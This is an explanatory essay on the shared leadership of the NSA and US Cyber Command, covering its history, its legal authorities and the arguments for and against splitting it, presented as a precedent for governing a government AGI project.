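# The shared leadership of the NSA and US Cyber Command as a precedent for commanding an AGI project

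## The two jobs and how one officer came to hold both

The National Security Agency (NSA) and United States Cyber Command are both part of the US Department of Defense. The NSA collects intelligence from foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Cyber Command plans and conducts military operations in computer networks. Both have their headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and since 2010 the Director of the NSA, normally a four-star general or admiral, has also been the Commander of Cyber Command. Officials call this arrangement the dual hat. General Joshua Rudd has held both posts since March 20, 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026).

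Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the Department of Defense fairly often gives one officer two posts, to align authorities and make more use of a senior officer's experience (GAO, *Defense Cybersecurity*, 2017). For example, the director of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which operates much of the military's network, also commands the part of Cyber Command that defends that network. The dual hat of the NSA and Cyber Command is more unusual because it joins a national intelligence agency, with customers well outside the military, to a command whose work includes attack.

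### Two missions that need the same access

The NSA's better-known job is signals intelligence, meaning information drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. In his January 2026 written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, Rudd listed cybersecurity alongside it. This work involves making codes and defenses for the systems that carry military and classified information, and helping to protect the companies that supply the armed forces. The NSA is also a combat support agency, a defense agency with a duty to serve forces in the field. Its customers include commanders in the Pacific who need to know what a foreign navy is planning. Cyber Command is also a customer, so the same person supplies intelligence as director of the NSA and receives it as commander of Cyber Command.

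Cyber Command is a combatant command, a top-level military command whose commander answers to the President through the Secretary of Defense. It is a unified command, which the law defines as one that has broad, continuing missions and draws its forces from at least two military departments (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2025). Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade* (Hoover Institution) lists three main tasks: defending the Defense Department's information systems, supporting other commanders with network operations, and defending the country against significant cyberattacks. Most of the people who do this work belong to 133 teams that the armed services train and supply. Some teams track foreign hackers who threaten the United States, some carry out operations for regional commanders, and some guard military networks. The teams had about 5,000 members when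 the last of them reached full strength in 2018, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*.

An operator who wants to spy on a foreign network or sabotage it first has to get inside. *Cyber Command, the NSA, and Operating in Cyberspace* (Schoka 2019), written by an Army officer then serving at Cyber Command, says the operator can either obtain a valid password and log in as a legitimate user or exploit a flaw in the system, which is more likely to set off an alarm. Both methods can be used for spying or sabotage. Schoka cites the view of General Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, that offensive operations and signals intelligence are technically indistinguishable.

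Attackers also need to get into a network early and stay there. Keith Alexander, the first officer to hold both jobs, told Congress in 2013 that cyber offense requires "a deep, persistent and pervasive presence on adversary networks", in testimony that Warner reproduces. A military force that waits for a war before it looks for a way in will probably be too late. Intelligence agencies build the same kind of long-term, hidden access for their own purposes, and the NSA had been doing so before Cyber Command existed. But an attack can expose the access it relied on, which also ends the spying done through it.

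### Title 10 and Title 50

If the two activities use the same technique, the difference between them has to be a legal one. Federal law is divided into numbered titles. Title 10 covers the armed forces, and Title 50 contains the main statutes on intelligence, so people in national security say "Title 10" to mean military authority and "Title 50" to mean intelligence authority.

Suppose a foreign army schedules its fuel deliveries on a server, and an American operator obtains a clerk's password and logs in. If the operator works for the NSA under Title 50, he copies the schedules to learn where the army is going, changes nothing and returns the following week. The operation succeeds only as long as the clerk doesn't notice. An operator working for Cyber Command under Title 10 logs in with the same password, but scrambles the schedules on the morning of a battle so that the tanks run out of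 fuel. Military planners sort such effects into what Schoka calls the "5 Ds" (deny, degrade, disrupt, deceive, destroy), most of which the victim will eventually notice. The two intrusions could be identical until the last few keystrokes, but they differ in their purpose, in the officials who approve them and in the congressional committees that hear about them.

Real operations do not fit this division neatly. Wall (2012) starts with the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Leon Panetta, then head of the Central Intelligence Agency, described it as a covert "Title 50" operation under his command, but also said that the "real commander" was Vice Admiral William McRaven, the military officer in charge of the assault. So the involvement of military officers does not settle which title applies. The line is even less clear in computer networks, because the long, quiet phase before an attack looks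 just like espionage. Watford (2024), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, argues that cyber operations effectively erase the boundary, and blames much of the resulting friction on bureaucracies protecting their own roles. Watford, a serving major at the time, recommends reaffirming the military's authority to collect cyber intelligence for itself.

Congress has nonetheless kept the powers of the two organizations separate in law. The section of the U.S. Code that governs the command, *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, states that it does not authorize intelligence activities of the kind that the Department would have to report to the intelligence committees. The officer who leads Cyber Command gets the NSA's powers only by also being its director, so the dual hat puts both sets of powers under one person without merging them.

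### Whom the officer answers to

Each post has its own superiors. As Commander of Cyber Command, the officer takes orders from the Secretary of Defense, who takes them from the President. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the President's principal military adviser, relays communications along this chain but has no command authority.

A civilian, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy, also oversees Cyber Command. By statute, this official's control covers only administration and support, such as readiness, specialized equipment and civilian staff. Operations remain under the military chain of command, so the Assistant Secretary can shape the force but cannot order it to enter or leave a foreign network. Rudd described the role more broadly to the Senate Armed Services Committee, saying that Cyber Command operates under the Assistant Secretary's "authority, direction,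 and control".

As Director of the NSA, the same officer answers to a different civilian, the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security, who controls the agency on the Secretary's behalf. For intelligence there is a further superior outside the Department altogether. This is the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies as a group, coordinates their priorities and directs the program that funds national intelligence. (Some of the NSA's cybersecurity work has yet another overseer, the Department's Chief Information Officer.)

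The commander's and the director's reporting lines are separate until they meet at the Secretary of Defense, and the NSA also has a line to the Director of National Intelligence. Below the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, no civilian directs the officer in both jobs. The Assistant Secretary for Cyber Policy has a say over the command, and the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security has a say over the agency. The Director of National Intelligence can set intelligence priorities but does not command military operations. When the two missions conflict, the officer who holds both jobs is the lowest-ranking person with authority over both missions.

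### From a small attack unit to a combatant command

The NSA director was already in charge of military network attack six years before Cyber Command opened. Warner traces this arrangement back to 1998, when the Defense Department set up a task force to defend its networks. Two years later the Clinton administration merged that task force with the military's few planners of network attacks. In 2004 Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld split the unit again, giving the defensive half to the head of the Defense Information Systems Agency and the offensive half, called Joint Functional Component Command–Network Warfare, to the NSA director. Both halves were under US Strategic Command, which also oversees nuclear forces.

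The NSA had trained teams and secret ways into adversaries' networks, but it lacked the legal authority to attack. A participant quoted in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, recalled that the government had to create "another entity" that could use the NSA's expertise and technology under different authorities. The director could then let the new military unit use the NSA's access to those networks. Schoka more bluntly describes Cyber Command in its earliest days as essentially an arm of the NSA that supplied the legal basis for operations the agency already knew how to carry out.

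In 2008 malicious code on a flash drive infected a military laptop in the Middle East and spread through the Department of Defense's classified and unclassified networks. That same year, by Warner's account, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates concluded that the offensive and defensive units belonged under one commander. On June 23, 2009, he issued the founding order, *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command* (Department of Defense, 2009). In it he told Strategic Command to build the new command beneath itself and close the two older units. He said he would recommend to the President that the NSA director command it, with a fourth star, and he named Fort Meade as the preferred site. He wanted the command working by October 2009 and fully operational a year later.

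The founding order provided for separate leaders only while the NSA director's post was vacant. The deputy commander would then run Cyber Command, and the NSA's deputy director would run the agency, until another general or admiral became director.

Cyber Command began work on May 21, 2010, about seven months late, under Alexander, who had run the NSA since 2005. It nominally reached full operation later that year, but its two predecessor units brought just over 500 positions between them, by Warner's figures, while planners expected the headquarters alone to need more than 900 within two years. The NSA filled much of the gap. The Congressional Research Service records that it lent the new command personnel, equipment and other resources. GAO's *The Evolution of CYBERCOM* (2017) explains the choice of commander as a way to get the organization running quickly. The command still depended on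 the NSA in 2019, when Schoka listed training, office space and access to signals intelligence among the things it could lose if the two quarreled.

Many of the people involved expected the arrangement to end once the command could stand alone. Schoka writes that it was always meant to be temporary. Admiral Michael Rogers, who succeeded Alexander in both posts in 2014, said while holding them that separation was "the right answer in the long term", and President Barack Obama called for a split in 2016. The expectation seems to have been real, but C4ISRNET's *What do DoD officials think of splitting NSA/CYBERCOM dual hat?* notes that the separation never had a clear timeline. Gates's order does not describe the dual hat as temporary and contains no end date, so the arrangement could continue without anyone having to renew it.

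The obvious time to end the dual hat was when Cyber Command became a full combatant command. Until 2018 it was a subordinate command, and its commander reported to the Secretary of Defense through the head of Strategic Command. Obama had wanted to promote it and give it a separate leader. In December 2016 Congress passed a law that required the promotion and set conditions for any split. President Donald Trump ordered the promotion in 2017, and it took effect on May 4, 2018, the day General Paul Nakasone replaced Rogers. Secretary of Defense James Mattis made no decision on the dual hat, so Nakasone took both jobs. The promotion enlarged the combined post, because its holder now reported directly to the Secretary of Defense on military operations while still running the NSA.

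The job has since also survived a change in the kind of officer who holds it. Warner points out that Alexander, Rogers and Nakasone all came to it with long experience in intelligence. Rudd came from special operations and from the second-highest post in the military's Indo-Pacific Command, and he told the Senate that he would first immerse himself in the technical expertise of both organizations.

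Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and an AGI project is a single program that a government runs or directs to build and use it. The leader of such a project might control a system that can both gather intelligence and act on it. The dual hat, under which one officer leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, is a precedent for giving one person both kinds of power, and people have argued about it for sixteen years. Related posts are already going to fewer people. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported in November that the Director of National Intelligence, who already had AI duties, would also temporarily run the White House cyber office.

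## The case for keeping one leader

The dual hat began as a way to get a new command running, but its defenders now support it for other reasons. FCW's *Should NSA and CyberCom split?* (2017) reported that Defense Department officials told the GAO the arrangement brought closer collaboration, faster decisions and more efficient use of resources. Later defenders have added that it makes one person accountable for the results of both organizations, and that separate chiefs would guard their own resources. These arguments have different premises, so some could succeed even if others fail.

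### Faster decisions

Suppose the NSA is reading messages on a foreign server that Cyber Command wants to shut down. Under the dual hat, both staffs take their case to the same officer, who decides. *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* (Di Pane, 2019), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, compares this officer to a referee. It argues that with separate leaders, the dispute might have to go up to the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council, the President's forum for security decisions. This is consistent with the reporting lines, which without a shared leader meet only at the Secretary's level.

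Officers who have run the two organizations describe similar benefits from having one leader. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then the acting head of both, told senators in April 2025 that the dual hat let him act with speed, agility and unity of effort (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). Lieutenant General Timothy Haugh, whom President Joe Biden nominated to succeed Nakasone, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2023) that coordination between two leaders would take more time and produce worse results. Rudd was more tentative, writing to the committee that separate leaders "could add time and complexity" because they would have to negotiate questions that one commander now settles.

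Faster decisions matter only if the two missions often conflict over urgent issues that standing rules can't settle. Neither Haugh nor Rudd said how often this happens or how much a second leader would slow decisions.

Hartman gave senators one figure about speed, but it measured the effect of a new approval process. Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the hearing, asked him about National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a directive from Trump's first term that set up a quicker process for approving offensive cyber operations. Hartman said the process had increased the ability to carry out operations tenfold. Rounds offered this as an example of what the dual hat and quick approval can do together. But the dual hat had existed since 2010, so it can't by itself explain an increase that came with a new approval process. One commander may well make better use of that process than two would,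 but the example suggests that much of the earlier delay came from getting permission, which is a separate problem from whether one officer or two are asking for it.

### Shared people, tools and access

Spies and attackers both need the lasting access to networks that Alexander described to Congress in 2013, so access that one organization builds is often useful to the other. Haugh described sharing in both directions, and in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh* (2023) he added that Cyber Command's operations can produce new leads for the NSA. He expected that after a split the NSA would know less about Cyber Command's work, which would put its own operations at greater risk. He also thought a split would complicate work with allies that do both signals intelligence and cyber operations.

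The two organizations also share people. Di Pane describes employees who did intelligence work for the NSA and then switched to military operations when Cyber Command needed them. A split could force these people to choose between the two, and replacements would take years to train. Di Pane cites testimony from the head of Army Cyber Command that the average operator can spend half of a six-year enlistment in training.

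All this is a good reason to keep the two organizations close, but a weaker reason to give them the same leader, because separate agencies can share staff and access by written agreement. The NSA and Cyber Command already have such agreements. Michael Sulmeyer, a Pentagon nominee who supported the dual hat, said in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Michael Sulmeyer* (2024) that support agreements and memoranda stop either mission from draining the other's resources.

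The two organizations have also come to depend on each other less. FedScoop's *Cyber Command and NSA still working to meet measures necessary to split* reports that Nakasone told the House Intelligence Committee the two now shared less infrastructure. He defended the single leader at the same hearing, but his reasons were speed and unity of effort.

### What a separate NSA might hold back

Agreements work only if both sides want to carry them out, and some defenders of the dual hat doubt that a separate NSA would. Di Pane expects that two leaders would each try to do the most for their own mission and become more protective of it. A director judged only on intelligence would have good reason, even acting in good faith, to refuse to share access with Cyber Command if a single attack might expose it. Cyber Command would probably suffer more from such refusals, since it has historically depended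 more on the NSA than the NSA has on it.

Two members of Congress raised this worry in *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader as officials shelve plan*, a 2025 report by the cybersecurity news site The Record. Rounds said that one leader prevents "a silo between the two organizations", and Representative Don Bacon, who chaired the House subcommittee on military cyber matters, said that separate commands "would create dysfunction".

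The NSA, as a combat support agency, already has a duty to help military commands. The Secretary of Defense could order a reluctant director to share, but would first have to find out that the director was holding back. If the NSA said that its access to a system was too fragile to use, few people outside the agency could tell whether this was true.

Rudd's own experience is some evidence on the other side. As deputy head of Indo-Pacific Command, he was a major customer of the NSA and called its support excellent, although that command has never shared a leader with the agency. The comparison is imperfect because the NSA can give a regional commander a report on a foreign navy and keep collecting from the same source. Cyber Command may want to use the source itself in a way that destroys it, which gives the NSA a stronger motive to refuse.

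### One person who answers for both missions

Haugh told the Armed Services Committee that perhaps the most critical advantage of the dual hat was having one decision maker responsible for the results of both organizations and accountable to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. Rudd gave the same reason in 2026.

The argument for keeping one leader is that an officer responsible for both intelligence and operations has a reason to weigh them fairly when an attack could ruin one of the NSA's sources. Officials call this an intelligence gain/loss decision. If the jobs were split, the head of Cyber Command would lose little by ruining the source, and the NSA director would lose little by blocking an attack that should have gone ahead.

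Two leaders could agree to share staff, but no agreement could make each fully responsible for the other's failures. This argument also doesn't depend on anything specific to computer networks, and it is the easiest of the four to extend to an AGI project whose leader could both gather intelligence and act on it.

The Secretary of Defense already answers for both missions, so defenders of the shared role must be arguing that someone lower down, who knows the details, should answer for both as well. That seems reasonable, but the Secretary has authority over both of the officer's jobs, while the Director of National Intelligence has a say in only one. An officer who sacrificed too much intelligence to please the Secretary might therefore face fewer effective complaints than one who made the opposite mistake.

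### Who makes the case

Most of the detailed testimony for the dual hat comes from people who held the combined post or were seeking it. Nakasone held it when he testified. Haugh and Rudd were nominees, and Hartman was the acting head and later, according to The Record, Trump's choice for the permanent job. These officers know the work better than almost anyone, but a nominee is unlikely to tell the Senate that the post should be split.

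Self-interest doesn't explain everything they say, though. While holding both posts, Rogers said that separating them was right in the long term. DefenseScoop's *Trump’s cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he’ll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat* (2026) quotes Rudd saying he would "assess continuously" whether the dual-hat arrangement was the most effective way to lead the two organizations.

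The dual hat also has supporters who don't stand to hold the job themselves. General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that it had helped both organizations do their work "better than each could do alone", The Record reported. In the same article, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, warned that "premature termination" could make the NSA and Cyber Command slower and less effective, an argument that leaves open a later split. Representative Jim Langevin, who led the House Armed Services Committee's cyber panel until he retired, asked what problem a split would solve and said he couldn't see one.

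### The Dunford review

In 2022 the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence commissioned a review of the dual hat, which ought to provide a more detached judgment. It was led by Joseph Dunford, a retired Marine general and former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Record's *New review will examine NSA and Cyber Command’s ‘dual hat’ structure* names the three officials who joined him:

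- Sulmeyer, then the Army's principal cyber adviser, who had earlier advised Nakasone.
- Susan Hennessey, a Justice Department official and former NSA lawyer.
- Austin Long, the vice deputy director for strategic stability on the Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman.

One of the site's sources said the three had no vested interest in the outcome. That is a little hard to accept of Sulmeyer, who had worked for Nakasone, though Hennessey's time at the NSA at least gave the group some knowledge of the other organization.

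The group examined the benefits and drawbacks of the dual hat. It consulted Nakasone and congressional staff, and finished within weeks, in late October 2022. According to The Record's *Review of NSA, Cyber Command leadership structure ends without official recommendation*, the group had no mandate to recommend keeping or ending the arrangement and made no formal recommendation. One source said all four members nonetheless agreed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

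The report is not public, but Nakasone (2023), in *Posture Statement of General Paul M. Nakasone*, quoted its best-known phrase to the Senate: "substantial benefits that present compelling evidence for retaining the existing structure". He also said that the report highlighted successes in defending elections and fighting ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. Haugh described another finding, that agreements and procedures had dealt with past problems over structure, budgets and oversight. Sulmeyer later told the Senate that in May 2023 the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Director of National Intelligence had informed Congress that they agreed on keeping one leader.

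Officials have since described the review in somewhat stronger terms than The Record's sources did. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations* (2023), Senator Jack Reed said the panel had "concluded" that the dual hat should continue. Rudd wrote in 2026 that the study had affirmed the arrangement as being in the nation's best interest. A finding of large benefits fits either account but isn't quite a recommendation.

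Haugh's summaries of the study also differ. In one answer to the Armed Services Committee he said that it dealt with past "concerns" about budgets and oversight, and in two others he called them "perceptions". Calling them "perceptions" suggests that the problems may not have been real, whereas "concerns" allows that they were. Without the study's text, nobody outside government can tell which the panel meant, or whether it compared the dual hat with a well-designed alternative under two leaders or only with the disruption of a split.

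Gavin Wilde, who had worked at the NSA and the National Security Council, told The Record he wasn't surprised by the result. He thought generals who grade their own work tend to find that everything is fine, and he wanted a franker assessment of the drawbacks. His criticism fits Dunford better than Hennessey, who was a civilian lawyer. Even so, the review is good evidence that four informed people saw real advantages in the dual hat, but much weaker evidence of how large those advantages are.

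### Elections and partner networks

The other main evidence is the record of operations. The two organizations have shared a leader for as long as Cyber Command has existed, so there is no period under separate leaders for comparison. The most one can do is ask which parts of each operation needed a single leader.

Before the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command and the NSA worked together in the Russia Small Group to counter Russian interference. Di Pane counts this among Cyber Command's successes, and notes that other military commands, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI also took part. In 2022 the two organizations staffed a joint Election Security Group. Nakasone reported that that year's midterms went from primaries to certification without significant foreign interference, and told senators this was due "in part" to the two organizations' work.

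A quiet election is hard to interpret, because foreign governments may have tried less hard or other defenses may have stopped them. Having one chief plausibly helped, since he could put people from the NSA and Cyber Command into one group without bargaining. But Homeland Security and the FBI were also essential, and they had their own leaders. If four organizations under three chiefs could defend an election together, they could probably have done it under four, perhaps with a slower start.

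In the second set of operations, which Cyber Command calls "hunt forward" missions, its teams go to partner countries and help them search their networks for intruders. By Nakasone's count, the teams deployed 40 times to 21 countries and worked on 59 networks between 2018 and March 2023. These missions led to the public release of more than 90 malware samples, which other defenders could then study.

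The best-known team arrived in Kyiv on December 3, 2021, less than three months before Russia's full-scale invasion, and began what Nakasone called a 70-day effort to improve Ukraine's defenses. The team grew from ten people to 30. Nakasone said it was valuable partly because of its ties to both "our command and our agency", since it could send its findings to both.

These figures show that the teams were busy, and the Kyiv mission was probably useful, but they are weak evidence about the value of the dual hat. The host country lets the team in, so such a mission depends less on the NSA's secret access to foreign networks and is unlikely to ruin one of the agency's sources. The team mainly needs the NSA to tell it what to look for, and the NSA wants to hear what it finds. Both sides gain from that exchange, so separate leaders would have little reason to refuse it. A better test would be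 an attack that used access the NSA wanted to keep, but the government rarely discloses the details of such cases.

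## The case for separate leaders

The Defense Department officials who praised the dual hat to GAO in 2017 also listed its drawbacks. GAO had sent questions to 25 parts of the Department, 14 of which gave full answers about the dual hat, and had interviewed officials at the NSA, Cyber Command and the Chief Information Officer's office. They named five problems:

- The two jobs might be too broad for one person.
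- Cyber Command's heavy use of the NSA's hacking tools made it more likely that an adversary would discover them.
- The two staffs clashed over missions that could not always both succeed.
- Other military commands feared that Cyber Command would get first call on the NSA's help.
- Staff found it hard to follow how the two organizations divided their resources.

In *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* (2017), the law professor Robert Chesney warned against reading too much into this list. GAO had reported only the Defense Department's view, although the Director of National Intelligence also has a stake in the question, and it gave too little detail for anyone to judge the evidence. The list also leaves out two objections that matter a great deal to critics outside the military. Some think a general shouldn't run the NSA at all, and some think the combined post is too powerful whoever holds it.

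### Two kinds of split

People who call for a "split" may want the President to appoint separate leaders but let the two organizations go on sharing operators, tools and buildings. Or they may want the government to divide those as well, so that each organization could work without the other.

An article in The Cipher Brief, published shortly before Cyber Command became a full combatant command, argued that most of the debate confuses these proposals and that the leaders could separate well before anything else did. It acknowledged that two leaders would fight over shared resources, but argued that waiting to separate everything at once was the bigger risk, because a split had seemed imminent for years and might never come. Obama's 2016 proposal was similar. According to GAO, he wanted separate leaders who would keep using the capabilities the two organizations had built together.

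Defense One (2020) pointed out a rough precedent for dividing only the leadership. Until 2004, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also headed the whole US intelligence community. Congress then created the Director of National Intelligence to do the wider job, and the CIA kept its powers. So Congress can take one job away from a leader without breaking up an agency. That separation was easier, though, because the CIA's spies did not share their daily work with the new Director's staff, whereas the NSA and Cyber Command would still want access to the same foreign networks after a split.

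### Too much for one person

The officer who leads the NSA and Cyber Command has a third job as chief of the Central Security Service, which links the NSA to the codebreaking units of the armed forces. Before Cyber Command's promotion, officials from both organizations told GAO that the work could become "overwhelming" for one person as the command's operations grew.

Retired Admiral James Stavridis told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "the jobs are too big", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Cyber Warriors Agree on Separation of Cyber Command and NSA*. Stavridis had held two posts at once himself, as head of US European Command and NATO's top military commander.

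Rudd's first months show how much a shared leader can have to manage at once. In September 2026, less than six months after he took over, he told the NSA's workforce that he was replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. He allowed 30 days for the change, which he had to oversee while also commanding Cyber Command. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) cites officials who said that Rudd and his deputy at the agency, Tim Kosiba, expected the change to "break things" and would have to adjust as they went.

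Defenders of shared leadership can answer that the military often gives senior officers two posts and that a deputy runs each organization day to day. GAO's examples include the general who leads both US Northern Command and the North American Aerospace Defense Command. Both organizations defend North America, though, so time spent on one will often help the other. Relying on deputies also weakens the case for a single decision maker, because the more the deputies take over, the less that person knows about either mission.

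The workload of leading both organizations seems to be one of the better arguments for a split, though GAO gave no example of a decision that went wrong because the officer was too busy, and two leaders would have some added work negotiating with each other. This argument supports only separate leaders, because each organization can have a full-time head without dividing the staff or the tools.

### A command that can always borrow

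Some critics think that Cyber Command will never mature while it can fall back on the NSA, according to a short summary of the debate in Chesney (2020), *Ending the “Dual-Hat” Arrangement for NSA and Cyber Command?*. When the NSA already has a way into a foreign network, Cyber Command can save time and money by using it. An officer who runs both organizations has little reason to pay for a second way in, even if building its own would make the command stronger in the long run.

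Di Pane reports that critics also say Cyber Command modeled its process for approving operations on the NSA's cautious approach to risk. Caution suits an agency that has to protect its sources, but a military force sometimes has to act quickly. Chesney writes that during the campaign against the Islamic State, some people thought Rogers favored the NSA's intelligence collection over Cyber Command's operations, and that this added to the pressure for a split.

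Chesney's earlier article has a good reply to the argument about dependence. Cyber Command relied on the NSA because it lacked people and tools, and the dual hat was part of the solution. He conceded that the arrangement might since have become a crutch. But the command's teams reached full strength under a shared leader, and Nakasone said the two organizations came to depend on each other less. So the claim that the command can't mature under the dual hat looks wrong. It might have matured faster with its own leader, but there is no way to check.

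Borrowing also puts the NSA's tools at risk. Each time an operator uses a hacking tool, the target has a chance to find, study and block it. If the NSA and Cyber Command share a tool, an easily detected military operation can make it useless to the NSA as well, and the government then has to replace it for both. Chesney agreed that the risk must rise with use, but he complained that GAO neither estimated the increase nor weighed it against the benefits of sharing.

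Officials had reason to worry about this in 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained and published a collection of NSA tools, one of which then played a part in the hugely damaging WannaCry and NotPetya malware outbreaks. Chesney did not blame Cyber Command for that leak. As Di Pane notes, the danger comes more from the two organizations' close working relationship than from their shared leader. Appointing separate leaders would not by itself stop the organizations from sharing tools, and a single leader could order Cyber Command to build its own, so the risk is a reason to separate the tools under either arrangement.

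### Who pays and who gets help

NSA officials told GAO that the agency spends its own resources on acquiring capabilities for Cyber Command, which critics see as a hidden subsidy. If money meant for intelligence pays for military operations, the NSA's other customers may get less, and Congress can't easily see what either organization costs. Separate leaders would each have a reason to check what one organization spends on the other, whereas a shared leader would be responsible for both budgets.

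Cyber Command's officials answered that they track the money as laws and regulations require. The NSA also had a written agreement with US Strategic Command, then Cyber Command's parent, that set out various costs of establishing and running the new command. The complaint GAO recorded, that staff did not always understand who was providing what, was milder than the charge of subsidy. Chesney thought better procedures could fix the confusion and that it should carry little weight in deciding whether to keep the dual hat, which seems right.

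The worry about favoritism is harder to fix with better accounts. The NSA has to help every military command, but its director runs only one of them. Cyber Command officials told GAO that they had heard this worry from other commands. Chesney pointed out that GAO described favoritism as a possibility, so it is unclear whether any had occurred. Rudd's praise for the support he received at Indo-Pacific Command is some evidence that it had not, at least there. Still, an NSA director with no command of his own would have less reason to play favorites, so this argument supports separate leaders even if the two organizations share everything else.

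### Telling a spy from a saboteur

Suppose engineers at a foreign power company find American code in the system that controls their grid. The United States might be studying the grid or preparing to shut it down. If one organization does both kinds of work, the foreign government can't tell which it is from knowing who planted the code. It may then assume the worst and retaliate against what was only spying.

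According to Chesney's 2020 summary, Dmitri Alperovitch, a cofounder of the security company CrowdStrike, has argued that separate institutions would send other governments a clearer signal. A government could treat an intrusion as espionage if it traced it to the NSA, but would have more reason to worry if it traced it to Cyber Command. Chesney says American analysts might similarly care whether Russian hackers work for the SVR, a civilian intelligence service, or the GRU, the military one.

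This argument works only if the foreign government finds the intrusion, traces it to the right American organization and believes that the two are separate. Appointing separate leaders wouldn't help with any of these. If the NSA and Cyber Command kept using the same tools and servers, they would leave the same traces, so the argument requires dividing the organizations as well. Even then, the NSA could find a way into a network and pass it to Cyber Command a month later. Cyber Command would also have a reason to make its intrusions look like the NSA's if foreign governments reacted less strongly to those. The Russian comparison has a similar weakness, because the GRU conducts both espionage and sabotage. Tracing an intrusion to the GRU is evidence of a planned attack, but the intrusion could still be espionage.

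Alperovitch is probably right that confusion about motives is dangerous, since each side may build up its forces in response to what it sees as preparations for war. But a split would reduce that confusion only a little, and only if it separated much more than the leadership.

### A general in charge of the NSA

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, including its collection of Americans' phone records. Obama asked a group of five people to review the government's practices. The result, the White House's *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), made 46 recommendations. Four of them concerned the structure of the NSA:

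- The Senate should confirm the director, civilians should be eligible, and the President should seriously consider a civilian for the next appointment.
- The NSA should concentrate on foreign intelligence, and its other missions should generally go elsewhere.
- The director should not also lead Cyber Command.
- The NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, should become a separate agency within the Defense Department.

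The President's Review Group based much of its case on a change in technology. During the Cold War, the NSA mostly listened to foreign systems that ordinary Americans never used. By 2013 soldiers, terrorists and American families were using the same kinds of phones, software and networks, so a weakness that the NSA could exploit in a war zone also existed in people's homes. The group wrote that wartime surveillance of the enemy has to be aggressive and largely unrestrained, but that the same rules can't apply at home. It thought that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had a large but hard-to-measure influence on decisions about collection. It wanted greater civilian control to keep the government from seeing these decisions in purely military terms.

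The group gave simpler reasons for a separate commander. Military doctrine does not normally put an intelligence service in control of combat. The NSA had given essential support to US Central Command in Iraq and Afghanistan, and it could support Cyber Command in the same way. The group also doubted that anyone starting from scratch would have created the NSA as it then stood.

The group saw a conflict of interest in keeping the defensive arm in the same agency as the attackers. People who have found a way into a piece of software may not want anyone to repair it, even if American companies use the same software. Attackers also tend to get more credit inside an agency, because a new source of intelligence impresses senior managers more than a quiet day on a well-defended network. The group accepted that attackers and defenders learn from each other and said the two would have to keep working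 together after a separation.

Common Dreams' *President Obama's NSA Review Group Is Typical Administration Whitewash* (2013) criticized the White House for rejecting a separate commander before receiving the review group's final report. The NSA has also kept the defensive mission, and cybersecurity is one of Rudd's five mission centers.

The NSA could have a civilian director only if someone else led Cyber Command, because a military officer has to lead a combatant command. Splitting the jobs would not guarantee a civilian director, however. The NSA had only military directors before the dual hat existed, and a President could split the jobs by appointing a second general.

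James Clapper, a retired general and former Director of National Intelligence, had a different objection. He told senators that it was not "healthy" for the NSA to be "essentially subordinated" to Cyber Command, which was then still part of Strategic Command, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The NSA was never formally subordinate to Cyber Command, because its director answers to the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security, so Clapper's concern is better understood as one about priorities. An officer planning a war may ask the NSA to help with that first, and diplomats and other civilian customers may have to wait. Rudd's reorganization has made this concern more current because, according to Matishak's sources, it is meant to get the NSA's intelligence to battlefields faster.

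Defenders can reply that supporting troops is part of the NSA's legal duty and that civilians already control the agency. Di Pane also describes the push for a split after Snowden's leak as largely political, with little basis in military necessity. This fairly describes how the push began, but the Review Group was trying to protect civil liberties as well as to win wars, so military necessity can't be the only test. The point about civilian control is stronger, but the civilians above the director depend on him for much of what they know about the agency.

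### Too much power in one post

The Cipher Brief article also argued that the most compelling reason for a split was the concentration of power, although the workload was the most obvious one. It described a hypothetical commander of US forces in the Pacific who was also the leading source of information about the Chinese threat. This commander would run the best-funded bureaucracy that dealt with China, spy on China, tamper with American products sold there and plan military operations against it. He could also decide which information about China was secret. The article argued that the officer in charge of the NSA and Cyber Command holds much the same position in cyberspace.

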